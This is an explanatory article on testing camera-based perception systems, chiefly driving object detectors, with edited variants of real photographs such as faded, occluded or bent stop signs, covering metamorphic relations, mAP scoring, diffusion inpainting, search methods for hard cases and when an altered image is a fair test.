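# Testing vision systems with realistic variants of real objects: fading, occlusion and changed shape

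## What a perception system is and how altered objects are used to test it

A perception system is the part of a machine that uses sensor data to identify which objects are present and where they are. In a car with driver assistance, the sensor is often a camera, and the system detects other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs. Similar software guides robot arms, inspects factory parts and detects signs of disease in medical images. One way to test such a system is to take a real photograph, alter one object in it in a way that could occur in the real world, and check whether the system still recognises the object. The original photograph is called the seed image, the altered copy is called a variant, and the model or machine being tested is called the system under test. Most research of this kind concerns road vehicles, and much of it tests object detectors, which are one type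 of model.

### What an object detector reports

For each image, an object detector produces a list of detections, each with a class label such as "stop sign", a rectangle around the supposed object (the bounding box), and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model computes this score itself, and detections with a score of 0.93 are not necessarily correct 93% of the time.

Testers score the list by comparing it with boxes and labels supplied by people, known as the ground truth. They measure the fit of a box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers their IoU from 1 to 0.5, the usual minimum for a match.

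A detector can miss an object, locate it correctly but assign it the wrong class, or report an object that isn't there. Each such error on one image is a failure, and a condition under which failures recur, such as red signs faded to pink, is a failure mode. A car that misses a stop sign may drive straight into a junction, while one that mistakes a red shopfront for a stop sign may brake unnecessarily.

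*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting detector errors, uses overlap thresholds to separate several types of error. A predicted box that overlaps a real object of another class with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. A box that overlaps no real object by more than 0.1 is a background error, the paper's term for a false detection. A box with the right class and an IoU between those limits is a localisation error. Other categories cover duplicates, boxes wrong in both class and place, and missed objects. A wrong class can lower a detector's score twice, as a false report of the class it named and as a miss of the true one.

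### Mean average precision, with an example

Researchers usually summarize all these errors in one number, mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the minimum confidence the tester requires, so the calculation goes through the detections from most to least confident.

Suppose a test set contains four stop signs, and a detector reports the following:

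| Confidence | Real stop sign? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring it, testers remove dips in the curve by replacing each precision with the highest value at the same or any higher recall, as *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes. For the stop signs, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that because the fourth sign never appears on the list. Their AP is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. If the set also holds two pedestrians, and the detector's entries for them are right, wrong and right, in that order, their AP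 is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.67, or 0.83. The mean over the two classes is 0.76.

The stricter score for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, averages results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lose credit. The four public models that Wang and Su (2019) tested in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* scored from 21 to 37 out of 100. The fast detectors in *GTR* (2026) reach 53.6 to 59.4, and the much larger *DINOv3* (2025) reaches 66.1, so failure counts from 2019 come from detectors far weaker than today's.

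### What a fixed test set leaves out

A high mAP shows only that a system did well on the photographs in its test set. Developers usually collect a large set of images, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training and test images therefore resemble each other and have similar gaps.

If one stop sign in 2,000 has faded to pink, a random test set with 500 stop signs has a 78% chance of containing no pink ones. A set with 6,000 would contain about three, and a detector that missed all three but found every other sign would lose only about 0.05 points out of 100 in AP, too little for anyone to notice. To get a hundred faded signs, a tester would need about 200,000 pictures of stop signs, and someone would then have to pick out the faded ones. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, consider it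 infeasible to collect every representative scenario before a driving system goes into use.

The same problem arises with models that choose driving actions. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark built around rare objects, also includes an ordinary test of 3,613 samples from driving clips held back from training. Each action's share of these samples is within 0.24 percentage points of its share in the full set of held-back clips. The test is therefore a fair measure of ordinary driving but a poor one of anything unusual. *CoLT-Drive* warns that a model can score well by learning what drivers mostly do and still fail when a rare object appears.

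### One stop sign, altered three ways

Altering a photograph gets around the shortage. For example, someone photographs a stop sign at a junction, an upright red octagon with white letters, and labels the picture once. An editor then makes three variants of the picture.

In one variant, the sign's red has faded to pale pink, as if by years of sun. The expected answer is "stop sign", with the same box as before. In another, a leafy branch hangs over the left half. The expected class is still "stop sign", but some labellers draw the box around the whole object and others only around the visible part, so the tester has to choose a convention before running the test. In the last variant, a lorry has hit the sign and bent its upper edge back. It is still a stop sign, but the correct box now follows the new outline.

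Real signs do get damaged in these ways. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), a study of automatic sign inspection, uses damage grades that include faded colours, dents, warping and bending. Even though the study is about damaged signs, it relied partly on edited pictures. Its damaged examples consist of 89 signs photographed for the project, 317 from a public collection and 300 made by artificial degradation.

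A tester should also record which part of an object is hidden, as well as how much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of 30 British road signs at seven levels of visibility, covered either from the bottom up or by random blocks. When the cover rose from the bottom of a "no stopping" sign, the upper text stayed readable until only about 30% of the sign was visible. Random blocks could cover any part, and at 20% visibility they could hide nearly everything that mattered.

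The unaltered photograph is as important as the variants. If a detector finds the sign in the original but misses it in the faded copy, the cause must be the fading or some trace of the editing, since the junction, the light and the camera are the same in both.

### The metamorphic relation

Software engineers worked out the logic of these paired tests well before anyone applied it to photographs. Ordinary testing needs an oracle, a way of knowing the correct output, but many programs have no practical one. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. With twelve points, all connected to each other, their formula gives almost ten million possible routes, too many to check by hand.

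Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking a relation between several of a program's outputs. For example, on a map without one-way streets, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester who does not know the right distance can still run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

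For images, write f for the detector, x for the seed image and T for an alteration, so that T(x) is the variant. If T is label-preserving, meaning that the object still belongs to its original class, then the relation is:

f(T(x)) ≈ f(x)

The sign ≈ means that the class is the same and the boxes overlap enough, while the confidence may move. This covers the faded sign. For the bent sign the correct box changes with the edit, so a more general form is useful:

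f(T(x)) ≈ T\*(f(x))

Here T\* is the change that the alteration makes to the correct answer. Fading leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the second formula becomes the first. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, uses both formulas. Adding snow to a picture should not change the detector's output, but recolouring a red light green should change the reported state from red to green.

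This saves a lot of labour. By applying three alterations at five severities each (severity being how far an alteration has gone), a tester can turn 200 labelled photographs into 3,000 variants without drawing any new boxes. The expected answer comes from the seed image's label or from the detector's own output on the seed. The method assumes that T preserved the label, which people can dispute for a sign faded almost to white.

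Comparing a model with itself does not reveal errors that the model repeats, though. A detector that overlooks the sign in both pictures still satisfies the relation. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), on models that read charts and figures, treats this as a known limit of consistency checks. When the two answers differ, the test also shows only that one is wrong, not which one. Testers can avoid both problems by using only seed images on which the detector was right, but they then need one label per seed.

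The measured failure rate depends strongly on how much disagreement ≈ allows, so it means little without the threshold used. Liu and colleagues applied such relations to models that steer a car from camera images. For one model, Chauffeur, the average share of violations was 37.8% at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02 and 7.3% at 0.05.

### Object insertion as a working example

Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (2023) applied the relation in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*. They cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them near a chosen object in another photograph, avoiding overlap as far as possible. In one picture, they added a mobile phone beside a man. The test passes only if the detector, a version of YOLO, still finds the man, labels him a person, and draws a box of similar shape and position around him.

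The tests used only objects that the detector had already found reliably, with a score above 0.70. This score multiplies the predicted probability by the IoU with the ground-truth box, so it depends on the seed's label. The pasted object started far away and moved closer in steps, towards the region that most influenced the detector's output. With five distances and 100 images at each, one object could undergo 500 tests. The failure rate, the share of tests that failed, averaged 14.2% before any retraining, equivalent to 71 failures in 500. Among objects with similar scores, those on which the model's predictions varied least tended to fail more often, so steady predictions are not necessarily robust.

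These edits change the man's surroundings but not the man, whereas fading, covering and bending alter the object itself. The relation is the same in both cases. The 14.2% is harder to interpret because the positions were chosen partly to cause errors. In the earlier study on which this method builds, Wang and Su compared two ways of placing a pasted bird. Random positions produced 1,454 errors, and positions close to an existing object produced 2,529, about 1.7 times as many. Their full experiment found errors on 38,345 of 292,206 images across eight detectors, or 13.1%. Figures like these show that failures are easy to find, but they do not estimate how often a detector fails on an ordinary street.

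### Four neighbouring kinds of test

Imperceptible pixel noise fits the same formula with a very different T. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. A person can't see the change, but it can make the model's output wrong. Calculating it requires knowledge of the model's internals, and sunlight or a falling branch will not produce that pattern by chance. Such tests are therefore relevant to deliberate attacks rather than to ordinary wear, such as a sign fading.

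Fog, blur and camera noise occur naturally, but they alter the whole image. Lambertenghi and colleagues catalogued 38 such perturbations, kept 32 for their experiments, and set the highest intensity just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene. They acknowledge that many of the 32 do not imitate anything that happens naturally on a road. If a detector misses a stop sign in artificial fog, the tester cannot tell whether the sign's paler red or the haze around it caused the miss. Some published figures combine changes to the whole image with changes to the object. Lu and colleagues report a 39.8% fall in mAP on altered images, but seven of their twelve transformations imitate weather or camera effects and only five edit the traffic lights, so the figure does not measure the effect of object changes alone.

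In a fully simulated scene, the tester controls everything, and the test can continue until the car stops or fails to stop. This is an advantage over tests on stored images, which earlier research cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues found inadequate for revealing failures of the whole driving system. But no part of the scene is a photograph, so a detector may fail because of the way the software draws a sign. Simulation and photo editing can share one set of relations. *AutoMT* (2025) repaints selected regions of real photographs with an image generator and, where a simulator is available, changes the simulated scenario instead.

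Collections of naturally difficult photographs avoid doubts about editing. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) concludes from preliminary experiments that little-used driving datasets hold useful signals about where models fall short. But each photograph needs its own label, and none comes with a matching photograph in which only the object's condition differs. A photograph of a faded sign on a desert road differs from one of a fresh sign in a city in its light, distance, background and probably camera, and any of these could explain why a system misses the faded sign. Such a photograph does show that signs in this condition exist, and testers can use it to check whether a failure first found on a variant also occurs with a real faded sign.

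## How the variants are made and how difficult ones are found

Most methods for altering one object in a photograph follow the same steps. To fade a stop sign, for example, the software first creates a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to the sign. It then removes the sign, fills the gap with plausible background, creates a version of the sign with paler paint and puts it where the original was. Finally, the tester runs the vision system on the edited photograph.

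Some edits don't need every step. Changing the colour of existing pixels leaves no gap to fill, but bending a sign leaves one where it exposes background that the camera never recorded.

Outlining objects used to take a lot of work. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) cites an average of over 90 minutes to annotate one street photograph by hand for a driving benchmark. Segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class or an object, can now do much of this work. *AutoMT*, for example, gets its masks from OneFormer, which separates people, cars, bicycles and other road users.

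### Recolouring pixels and pasting cut-outs

The simplest edits need no image generator. Woodlief and colleagues recoloured cars by converting each pixel to hue, saturation and lightness and then shifting the hue, so that a red car turned blue but kept its shading. The windows stayed dark because a nearly black pixel looks black whatever its hue. Nearly white pixels likewise stay white, so on pale cars the program first darkened the lightest pixels and raised their saturation. Each edit took about a tenth of a second. The program didn't distinguish paint from lamps, so the blue car also got blue brake lights, and strong glare on the bodywork turned into blotches.

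To add an object, the program cut a car or a pedestrian out of one photograph and pasted it at the same pixel position in another. Both photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with a class label for every pixel. The program first checked that the two photographs' vanishing points, where parallel lines such as kerbs appear to meet, were in the same quarter of the frame, so that the object's size and angle would roughly fit. It also required the lower left corner of the object's bounding box to be on the road, and the object's median brightness to be within about 2% of the brightness of the area it would cover. It added no shadows, and it sometimes pasted a car over a pedestrian.

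Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 variants with a recoloured car, 50,000 with an added car and 50,000 with an added person. They ran five segmentation systems on all of them and recorded an inconsistency whenever the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. This happened in 1,210 of 750,000 runs (0.16%). Added cars caused 877 of the drops and added people caused 280. Recoloured cars caused 53, about one in every 4,700 runs on those variants.

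They conclude that the systems are robust to a car's colour. That's plausible, since cars are sold in many colours and presumably appear in many colours in the training images. But the result is weak evidence that the systems are robust to the colour of a stop sign, which is nearly always red. The measure also gives more weight to large objects, since a distant car that fills half a percent of the picture can go entirely unrecognised without causing a one-point drop.

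Many of the errors caused by pasted objects occurred because the object covered something else. In one image, a pasted car hid part of a truck, and a system called EfficientPS labelled portions of the truck as building, which lowered its score on that image by 23.3 points. Of the five systems, the two with the best ordinary scores also had the most inconsistencies, 211 and 477. However, for four of the systems, the researchers judged that 47% to 75% of the images behind drops of five points or more were unrealistic.

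### How diffusion fills a gap

Woodlief and colleagues also tried to remove a car and fill the space with road. They used a 2018 model for inpainting (filling in a missing region of a picture), which left distortions and odd lighting where the car had been. They found that such tools did worse on larger regions, and they left removal out of their tests. Diffusion models have since made removal much more practical.

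A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, describe its training as a long series of small additions of noise:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + εₙ

Here x₀ is a real photograph and εₙ is a fresh layer of random noise. After enough steps, nothing of the photograph is visible. A neural network learns to reverse this process by estimating either the noise in a noisy picture or the clean picture underneath. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise, removes some of the estimated noise, and repeats this until a clean picture is left.

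The result looks like a photograph because the network has learned from its training images which patterns usually lie beneath the noise. A text prompt steers the estimates, so the same noise can become a dog with one prompt and a bus with another. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, save computation by running the process on a compressed version of the picture, then convert the result back into pixels.

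For inpainting, the software blanks out the masked region and gives the model the mask and the rest of the photograph. The surrounding picture influences every step as the model generates the missing part, so the new part tends to match the light and edges around it.

In practice this still needs supervision. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects onto roads. Early results had unnaturally sharp edges, which became smoother when the researchers gave the model a 512 by 512 pixel crop around the object instead of the whole image. The model sometimes painted no object or removed an existing one, and the researchers had to filter out these images by hand.

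Driving systems also use video and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If software edits each video frame separately, the new object may change from one frame to the next. *AutoMT* therefore edits one image with an inpainting model called FLUX.1-Fill and has a video generator continue the scene. With lidar, an object painted only into the camera picture would be missing from the laser data, so *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) inpaints both at once. The user supplies one picture of the object and a three-dimensional box that sets its position in the scene. The box makes the object's size fit its distance, which a flat mask cannot guarantee.

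The instruction can also come from another model. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a captioning model describes an existing image, a language model writes new descriptions, and a diffusion model generates images to match. This yielded 10,000 test cases for a driving dataset and 125,000 for ImageNet, a large image classification dataset.

### Changing one property and keeping the rest

An inpainting model given the prompt "a faded stop sign" may well generate a different stop sign, with other lettering or a thicker border. If a detector then misses it, the tester can't attribute the miss to the fading. The edit therefore has to change only the sign's paint.

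*Alterbute* (Reiss, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion model that changes an object's colour, texture, material or shape while keeping its identity. Hardly any pairs of photographs exist that show the same object in the same scene with one property changed, so the researchers trained the model on an easier task for which they could find examples.

Google's Gemini model named the objects in the photographs, which were then grouped by specific product, such as "Porsche 911 Carrera". This gave 69,744 groups with about 1.08 million labelled images. During training, the image-generating model receives a scene with the object greyed out, a mask showing where it belongs, a text listing its properties, and a reference picture of another object from the same group. It then reconstructs the original object. Because the reference Porsche may be red and the original blue, the model learns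 to take the identity from the reference picture and the colour from the text.

When someone edits a photograph, the reference picture shows the object itself. For the stop sign, the software outlines the sign, crops a copy as the reference, greys out the original in the photograph and adds a short prompt such as "color: pale pink". The background and the mask come from the same photograph, so the rest of the scene should stay the same.

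To change an object's colour, texture or material, *Alterbute* masks the object along its exact outline. A new shape's outline is not known in advance, so for shape changes the software masks a rectangle around the object instead. The background inside the rectangle can then change too, and Reiss and colleagues suggest removing the object first to prevent this. They also report that rigid objects sometimes come out with unrealistic or unintended shapes. Road signs are rigid, so the method is safer for changing a sign's colour than for bending it.

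In the evaluation, 166 participants compared edited pictures from *Alterbute* with those from seven other methods. They preferred *Alterbute* in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the other method, though the benchmark contained only 30 objects and 100 edits. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that some proprietary editors achieve comparable results. They asked participants whether the edit matched the prompt and whether the object still looked similar, but they ran no detector on the pictures, so the method's value for testing is still unknown. A prompt such as "pale pink" also doesn't specify an exact amount of fading, so a tester who wants five even grades would have to measure the colour in the edited pictures.

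### Using the detector's own errors to choose the edit

In all these methods, a person or a random draw decides what to change. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020) instead used the detector's response to search for a new appearance of a real object that people would still recognise but that YOLOv3, a fast detector popular at the time, would get wrong.

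The synthesiser describes an object with two sets of numbers, called codes. The shape code records which pixels belong to each part of the object. The appearance code holds one list of numbers for each part, describing its colours and textures. A decoder network draws an object from the two codes, which can come from different photographs, so it can, for example, draw one cow in the pose of another. The synthesiser learned to do this by reconstructing objects from COCO and by transferring appearances between objects of the same class.

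To edit a photograph, the software removes the object, fills the gap with an inpainting model, draws the object again in its old pose and pastes it back. It then adjusts the appearance code to increase the detector's error. Without limits, this adjustment tends to push the code into regions where the synthesiser draws nonsense, and nonsense also fools the detector. Shetty and colleagues prevented this by allowing only weighted averages of the codes of real objects of the same class, which they call guiding templates. For part k of the object and n templates, the new code is

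Vₖ = αₖ₁Vₖ₁ + αₖ₂Vₖ₂ + … + αₖₙVₖₙ

where Vₖ₁ is the code of part k in the first template and αₖ₁ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. To ensure this, the software computes each weight from a freely adjustable number a:

αₖⱼ = exp(aₖⱼ) / (exp(aₖ₁) + … + exp(aₖₙ))

Suppose a cow has two templates, one brown and one white, and the code for its back has only two numbers (real codes have many more). The brown template's code is (0.8, 0.2) and the white one's is (0.2, 0.6). If both templates' adjustable numbers are 0, each template gets a weight of 0.5, and the new code is (0.5, 0.4). If the brown template's adjustable number rises to 1.1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the code becomes (0.65, 0.30). Every result lies on the straight line between the two templates' codes, so no weights can produce (1.0, 0.1).

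Each part has its own weights, so the cow can have a mostly brown back and a mostly white head even if none of the templates does. The limit does not guarantee realism, because a mixture of real parts may form an animal that nobody has ever seen.

The software finds the weights by gradient ascent. It calculates how changing each weight would alter the detector's error, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error, redraws the object and repeats. The error combines two terms, one for failing to notice an object and one for naming the wrong class, and the tester can choose how much each counts. Ten steps were enough to find a difficult variant. In one example, the detector's confidence in a ball was 1.00 in the original photograph, 0.95 after four steps and 0.70 after six. After eight steps, the ball had blended into the background and the detector no longer found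 it.

Shetty and colleagues edited about 37,000 COCO images in each of three ways and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50:

| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 81.2 |
| Appearance of one object edited | 62.4 |
| Appearance and position of one object edited | 59.5 |
| Appearance and position of two objects edited | 46.5 |

Changing the appearance of one object per image lowered the detector's score by 18.8 points. Changing two lowered it by 34.7 points, or 43% of the original score. The paper reports this as a 57% drop, but 57% is the share that remained. The starting score of 81.2 is high because the detector had trained on these photographs; it scored 46.1 on COCO's test images. The losses are measured against unedited photographs, so they also include any effect of the redrawing itself.

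The scores cover every object in the picture, including those that nobody edited. When only appearance changed, the detector's confidence fell for 75% of the edited objects and 59% of the other objects in the same images. These percentages count any fall, however small, and are not failure rates. Random fluctuation alone might lower the confidence for about half of the objects, so the 59% is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears.

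People coped much better with the edits. Three observers judged each of 250 real and 250 edited objects, and the majority considered the label correct for 99% of the real ones and 93% of the edited ones. Wrong labels on 7% of the edited objects can explain only a small part of the 18.8-point loss, because most objects in the images kept their original appearance. But the observers found the edited objects unusual. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means very typical, most real objects scored 4 or 5 and most edited ones scored between 2 and 3.

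This difference in typicality probably explains some of the detector's errors. Even on real, unedited photographs, it was right for over 70% of the objects that people rated 5, but for only 35% to 40% of those rated between 1 and 3.

The researchers sorted the failures they examined into four mechanisms, without counting how often each occurred:

- **Camouflage:** the object takes on the colours of its background. A frisbee, a stop sign and a fire hydrant disappeared from the detector's output in this way.
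- **Occlusion:** where the software could also move the object, it sometimes placed it partly in front of another one, which the detector then missed.
- **Appearance:** a small change of colour or texture produces the wrong class. A cow became a horse, and a slight change of hue turned a person into a dog.
- **Context:** the surroundings outweigh the object's own features. The detector labelled a dog a sheep after its coat turned white, with real sheep nearby.

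The stop sign in the first group is relevant to fading because a sign that loses its red also loses contrast with a pale background. But the software could use any mixture of real appearances that fooled the detector, and was not limited to the changes that sun damage causes.

### Retraining on the difficult images

Shetty and colleagues also used the edited images for training. In each of four rounds, they attacked the detector, then retrained it on real images and the resulting edited ones, with two edited objects per image. On COCO's test images, mAP rose to 47.1, compared with 46.2 for a detector retrained on real images alone. On Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, it rose from 66.9 to 67.7. The largest gain was on UnRel, a set of objects in unusual situations, where it rose from 38.8 to 40.8.

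Driving images gave similar results. The score rose from 50.7 to 51.4 on BDD100k, a set of American street scenes, and from 34.7 to 35.1 on Chinese street scenes that the detector had not trained on. Here the best results came from edits that left the object in place and were meant only to make the detector miss it. BDD100k has just ten classes, which differ a lot from each other, so making a detector confuse them took drastic, unrealistic changes.

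Without the limit to weighted averages, the retrained detector scored 45.8 on COCO and 37.9 on UnRel, worse than a detector retrained on real images alone. This supports the limit, since it suggests that a detector learns little from pictures that merely make it fail. Even with the limit, the gains were between 0.4 and 2.1 points, small compared with the losses from the attack. The gains also don't show how well the retrained detector would handle a new attack of the same kind.

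### What newer detectors miss

These results date from 2020, and YOLOv3 is far weaker than current detectors. A better detector may rely less on the colour of a cow's coat, but ordinary test scores can't show whether it does.

Mütze and colleagues used diffusion inpainting to test newer models called open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes instead of a fixed list of classes. They started with 179 street scenes from LostAndFound, a dataset of objects lying on roads. They replaced each object many times with an odd, invented one, using prompts made from up to four random dictionary words, and kept 3,539 images. They counted an object as found if a detection with a confidence of at least 0.1 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5.

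| Detector and prompt | Missed, real objects (of 179) | Missed, inpainted objects (of 3,539) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 25 (14%) | 582 (16%) |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 79 (44%) | 1,921 (54%) |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 46 (26%) | 1,747 (49%) |
| Faster R-CNN (older type, no prompt) | 142 (79%) | 1,356 (38%) |

With its better prompt, Grounding DINO missed about one inpainted object in six, even though each covered at least 3,000 pixels. It missed real objects almost as often, so the generated images were not much harder for it. The wording of the prompt made a far larger difference. The confidence threshold was also very low, and under the prompt "object" the detector reported nearly ten false detections per inpainted image. A practical system would need a higher threshold and would then miss at least as many objects. (Some of the false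 detections may have been real objects without labels.)

When Mütze and colleagues generated more sets of objects at the same places, the misses kept occurring in the same scenes, and most scenes produced none. An object's location mattered more than what the object was. This is a reason to use many seed images when testing altered objects, since results from a thousand variants of one scene may mostly reflect that scene.

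The experiment shows that newer detectors still miss large, clearly visible objects on the road. It swaps one object for another, so it can't show how much a change of colour alone would reduce Grounding DINO's performance, and the miss rates are not comparable with the fall in mAP that Shetty and colleagues measured.

### Random, gradient and genetic search

A tester who can generate millions of variants needs a way to choose which ones to use. Woodlief and colleagues chose the variants for their pasting tests at random. Random choice requires no knowledge of the system and isn't biased toward any particular weakness, but only a small share of the tests reveal failures. New failures were still appearing at a steady rate after 150,000 tests.

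Gradient search, as in the attack on YOLOv3, finds failures much faster than random trials. An earlier method cited by Shetty and colleagues, which tried random colour changes on a simpler image classifier, needed about 200 trials to succeed in half of the cases. But gradient search requires access to the detector's internal workings, and the editing software must also allow gradients to be calculated through it. A tester who has only a finished car, or a commercial detector on a remote server, can't use gradient search directly.

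Weissl and colleagues have since combined gradient search with diffusion. They attach a small adjustable network to a fixed diffusion model and tune the network separately for each test until the picture causes the failure they want. They report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than with earlier generators, at a similar running time. However, their method starts from random noise rather than from a real photograph, so testers can't compare a seed image with its variant.

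Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, started from photographs and altered everything except the object. They outlined a white car, a lorry or a drone, inverted the mask to cover the background, and had Stable Diffusion paint new surroundings from prompts describing fog, snow, night, glare or autumn trees. At each denoising step, they adjusted the noise to raise the detector's error. The object's pixels stayed the same, so any new error came from the surroundings or from the way the software had painted them.

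Of the generated images, 6.58% caused a failure. The paper does not state the total number of images. Five failures in 76 would give this figure, and the researchers compared 76 car images with the seed, but elsewhere they analysed 81 failing car images. They give no failure rate for images made without guidance, so it is unknown how much the search contributed. The detector often missed cars in fog, rain and other low-contrast scenes, while high-contrast pictures with bright green foliage tended not to cause failures. In some pictures where the road was visible behind the car's roof, the detector reported a truck.

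Genetic search needs only the system's outputs. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, applied it to image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture. They searched among the codes from which an image generator draws its pictures, and scored each picture x with a fitness function:

fitness(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

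If a classifier gives a handwritten 9 a confidence of 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for "4", the fitness is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If an altered version gets 0.45 for "9" and 0.48 for "4", the fitness is −0.03. A negative fitness means the classifier has chosen the wrong class, so the search minimizes the fitness.

It starts with a code whose picture the classifier gets right and makes 25 slightly different copies. The generator draws all 25, the classifier labels them, and the 10 with the lowest fitness survive. The software then fills the 15 empty places with offspring. Each takes the first part of its code from one survivor and the rest from another, and then undergoes a mutation:

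z′ = z + ε · δ

Here z is the code, ε is a list of random numbers and δ sets the size of the change. If a round brings no improvement, δ doubles, which helps the search get out of dead ends. The search stops at the first wrong answer or after 250 rounds.

This can be slow, because a full search evaluates up to 6,250 pictures for one seed. The diffusion model needed almost two seconds for each ImageNet picture, so generating all 6,250 one at a time would take more than three hours. The method also offers little control over what changes, because in many generators a single number in the code affects several properties at once, such as pose and colour. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), the StyleGAN family of generators separates these properties better, which makes it easier to tell which one caused a failure.

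### Why a searched failure rate is not a rate of occurrence

The experiments by Maryam and colleagues show how much a failure rate can depend on the search. One of their classifiers recognised handwritten digits with a training accuracy of 99.46%. With small mutations and one type of generator, the search found a wrong answer from this classifier for 4% of the 99 seeds. With mutations that started out ten times larger, it found one for all 99 of the same seeds. People also judged that many of the altered pictures no longer showed the original digit.

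Even the 100% does not mean that the classifier was usually wrong. The search needed an average of about 63 rounds of 25 pictures, or nearly 1,600 evaluations, to find each error. It measured the share of seeds for which at least one failing variant turned up within the budget. The rate of occurrence is a different quantity:

rate of occurrence = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … + pₘFₘ

Here p₁ is the share of real objects in the first condition, and F₁ is the share of those objects on which the system fails. The sum covers all m conditions that occur where people use the system. A search looks for conditions with a high F and ignores p.

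Suppose a detector is tested on 100 stop signs, each of which could have any of 1,000 appearances, and it misses every sign in two of these appearances. A thorough search finds a failure for all 100 signs, which gives a failure rate of 100%. Choosing appearances at random, with each equally likely, gives a rate of about 0.2%. The rate on the road depends instead on how common the two appearances are there. If only one real sign in 20,000 has either of them, the detector misses 0.005% of signs. If one of them is the pale pink that strong sun produces, and a tenth of the signs in a hot region have faded to it, the detector misses at least 10% of the signs there.

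Random testing gets closer to the rate of occurrence only if the tester draws conditions as often as they occur. In the tests that produced their 0.16%, Woodlief and colleagues instead gave each of their three edits an equal share and pasted objects wherever their checks allowed. To estimate a rate for faded signs, a tester would have to survey how faded the signs in the operating domain are and weight the test results accordingly.

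Failure rates on images found by search are also hard to compare between detectors. A gradient search tunes images to one model's particular weaknesses, so a second model may do better on them without being more robust in general. A fairer comparison runs a separate search against each model, with the same editor, permitted changes and search budget. Failures may still exist when a search finds none. In the digit experiment, small mutations produced no failures for 96% of the seeds, but larger ones then produced failures for all of them.

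## When an altered image is a fair test

A detector's wrong answer on an altered image counts against it only if the image is a fair test. If a genetic search has altered a handwritten 9 until people no longer see a 9, a classifier that labels it a 4 may well be right. Testers therefore have to check four separate properties of the image before they count the answer as an error.

### Four properties of a variant

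A variant is valid if people still recognise it as a picture from the domain that the system is meant to handle. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires that a human expert can confidently give the picture a label from that domain. Ordinary programs can often detect invalid inputs themselves. For example, a square-root function can reject a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as some animal.

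A valid picture can have the wrong label. Suppose an editor tries to make a speed-limit sign look worn and turns "100" into "10" in the process. The picture is valid because anyone can read the new sign, but the edit has changed the correct label from 100 to 10, so a detector that reports 10 is right.

A label-preserving image can be implausible, meaning that it shows something that could not occur in the world. A stop sign hanging in the air a metre above its post is still a stop sign. Riccio and Tonella make the same distinction between validity and realism. Their example is a digitally altered dog that people recognise as an animal even though it looks extremely unrealistic.

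A plausible image can show something very rare. Bees could settle on the lower half of a stop sign, but a tester might photograph junctions for years without seeing it happen. How often a scene occurs in the operating domain affects how much a failure matters for safety, but not whether the test was fair.

A picture can have one of the later of these properties without having all the earlier ones. For example, a road sign in a whiteout is plausible, and in some places common, but nobody can tell what it is.

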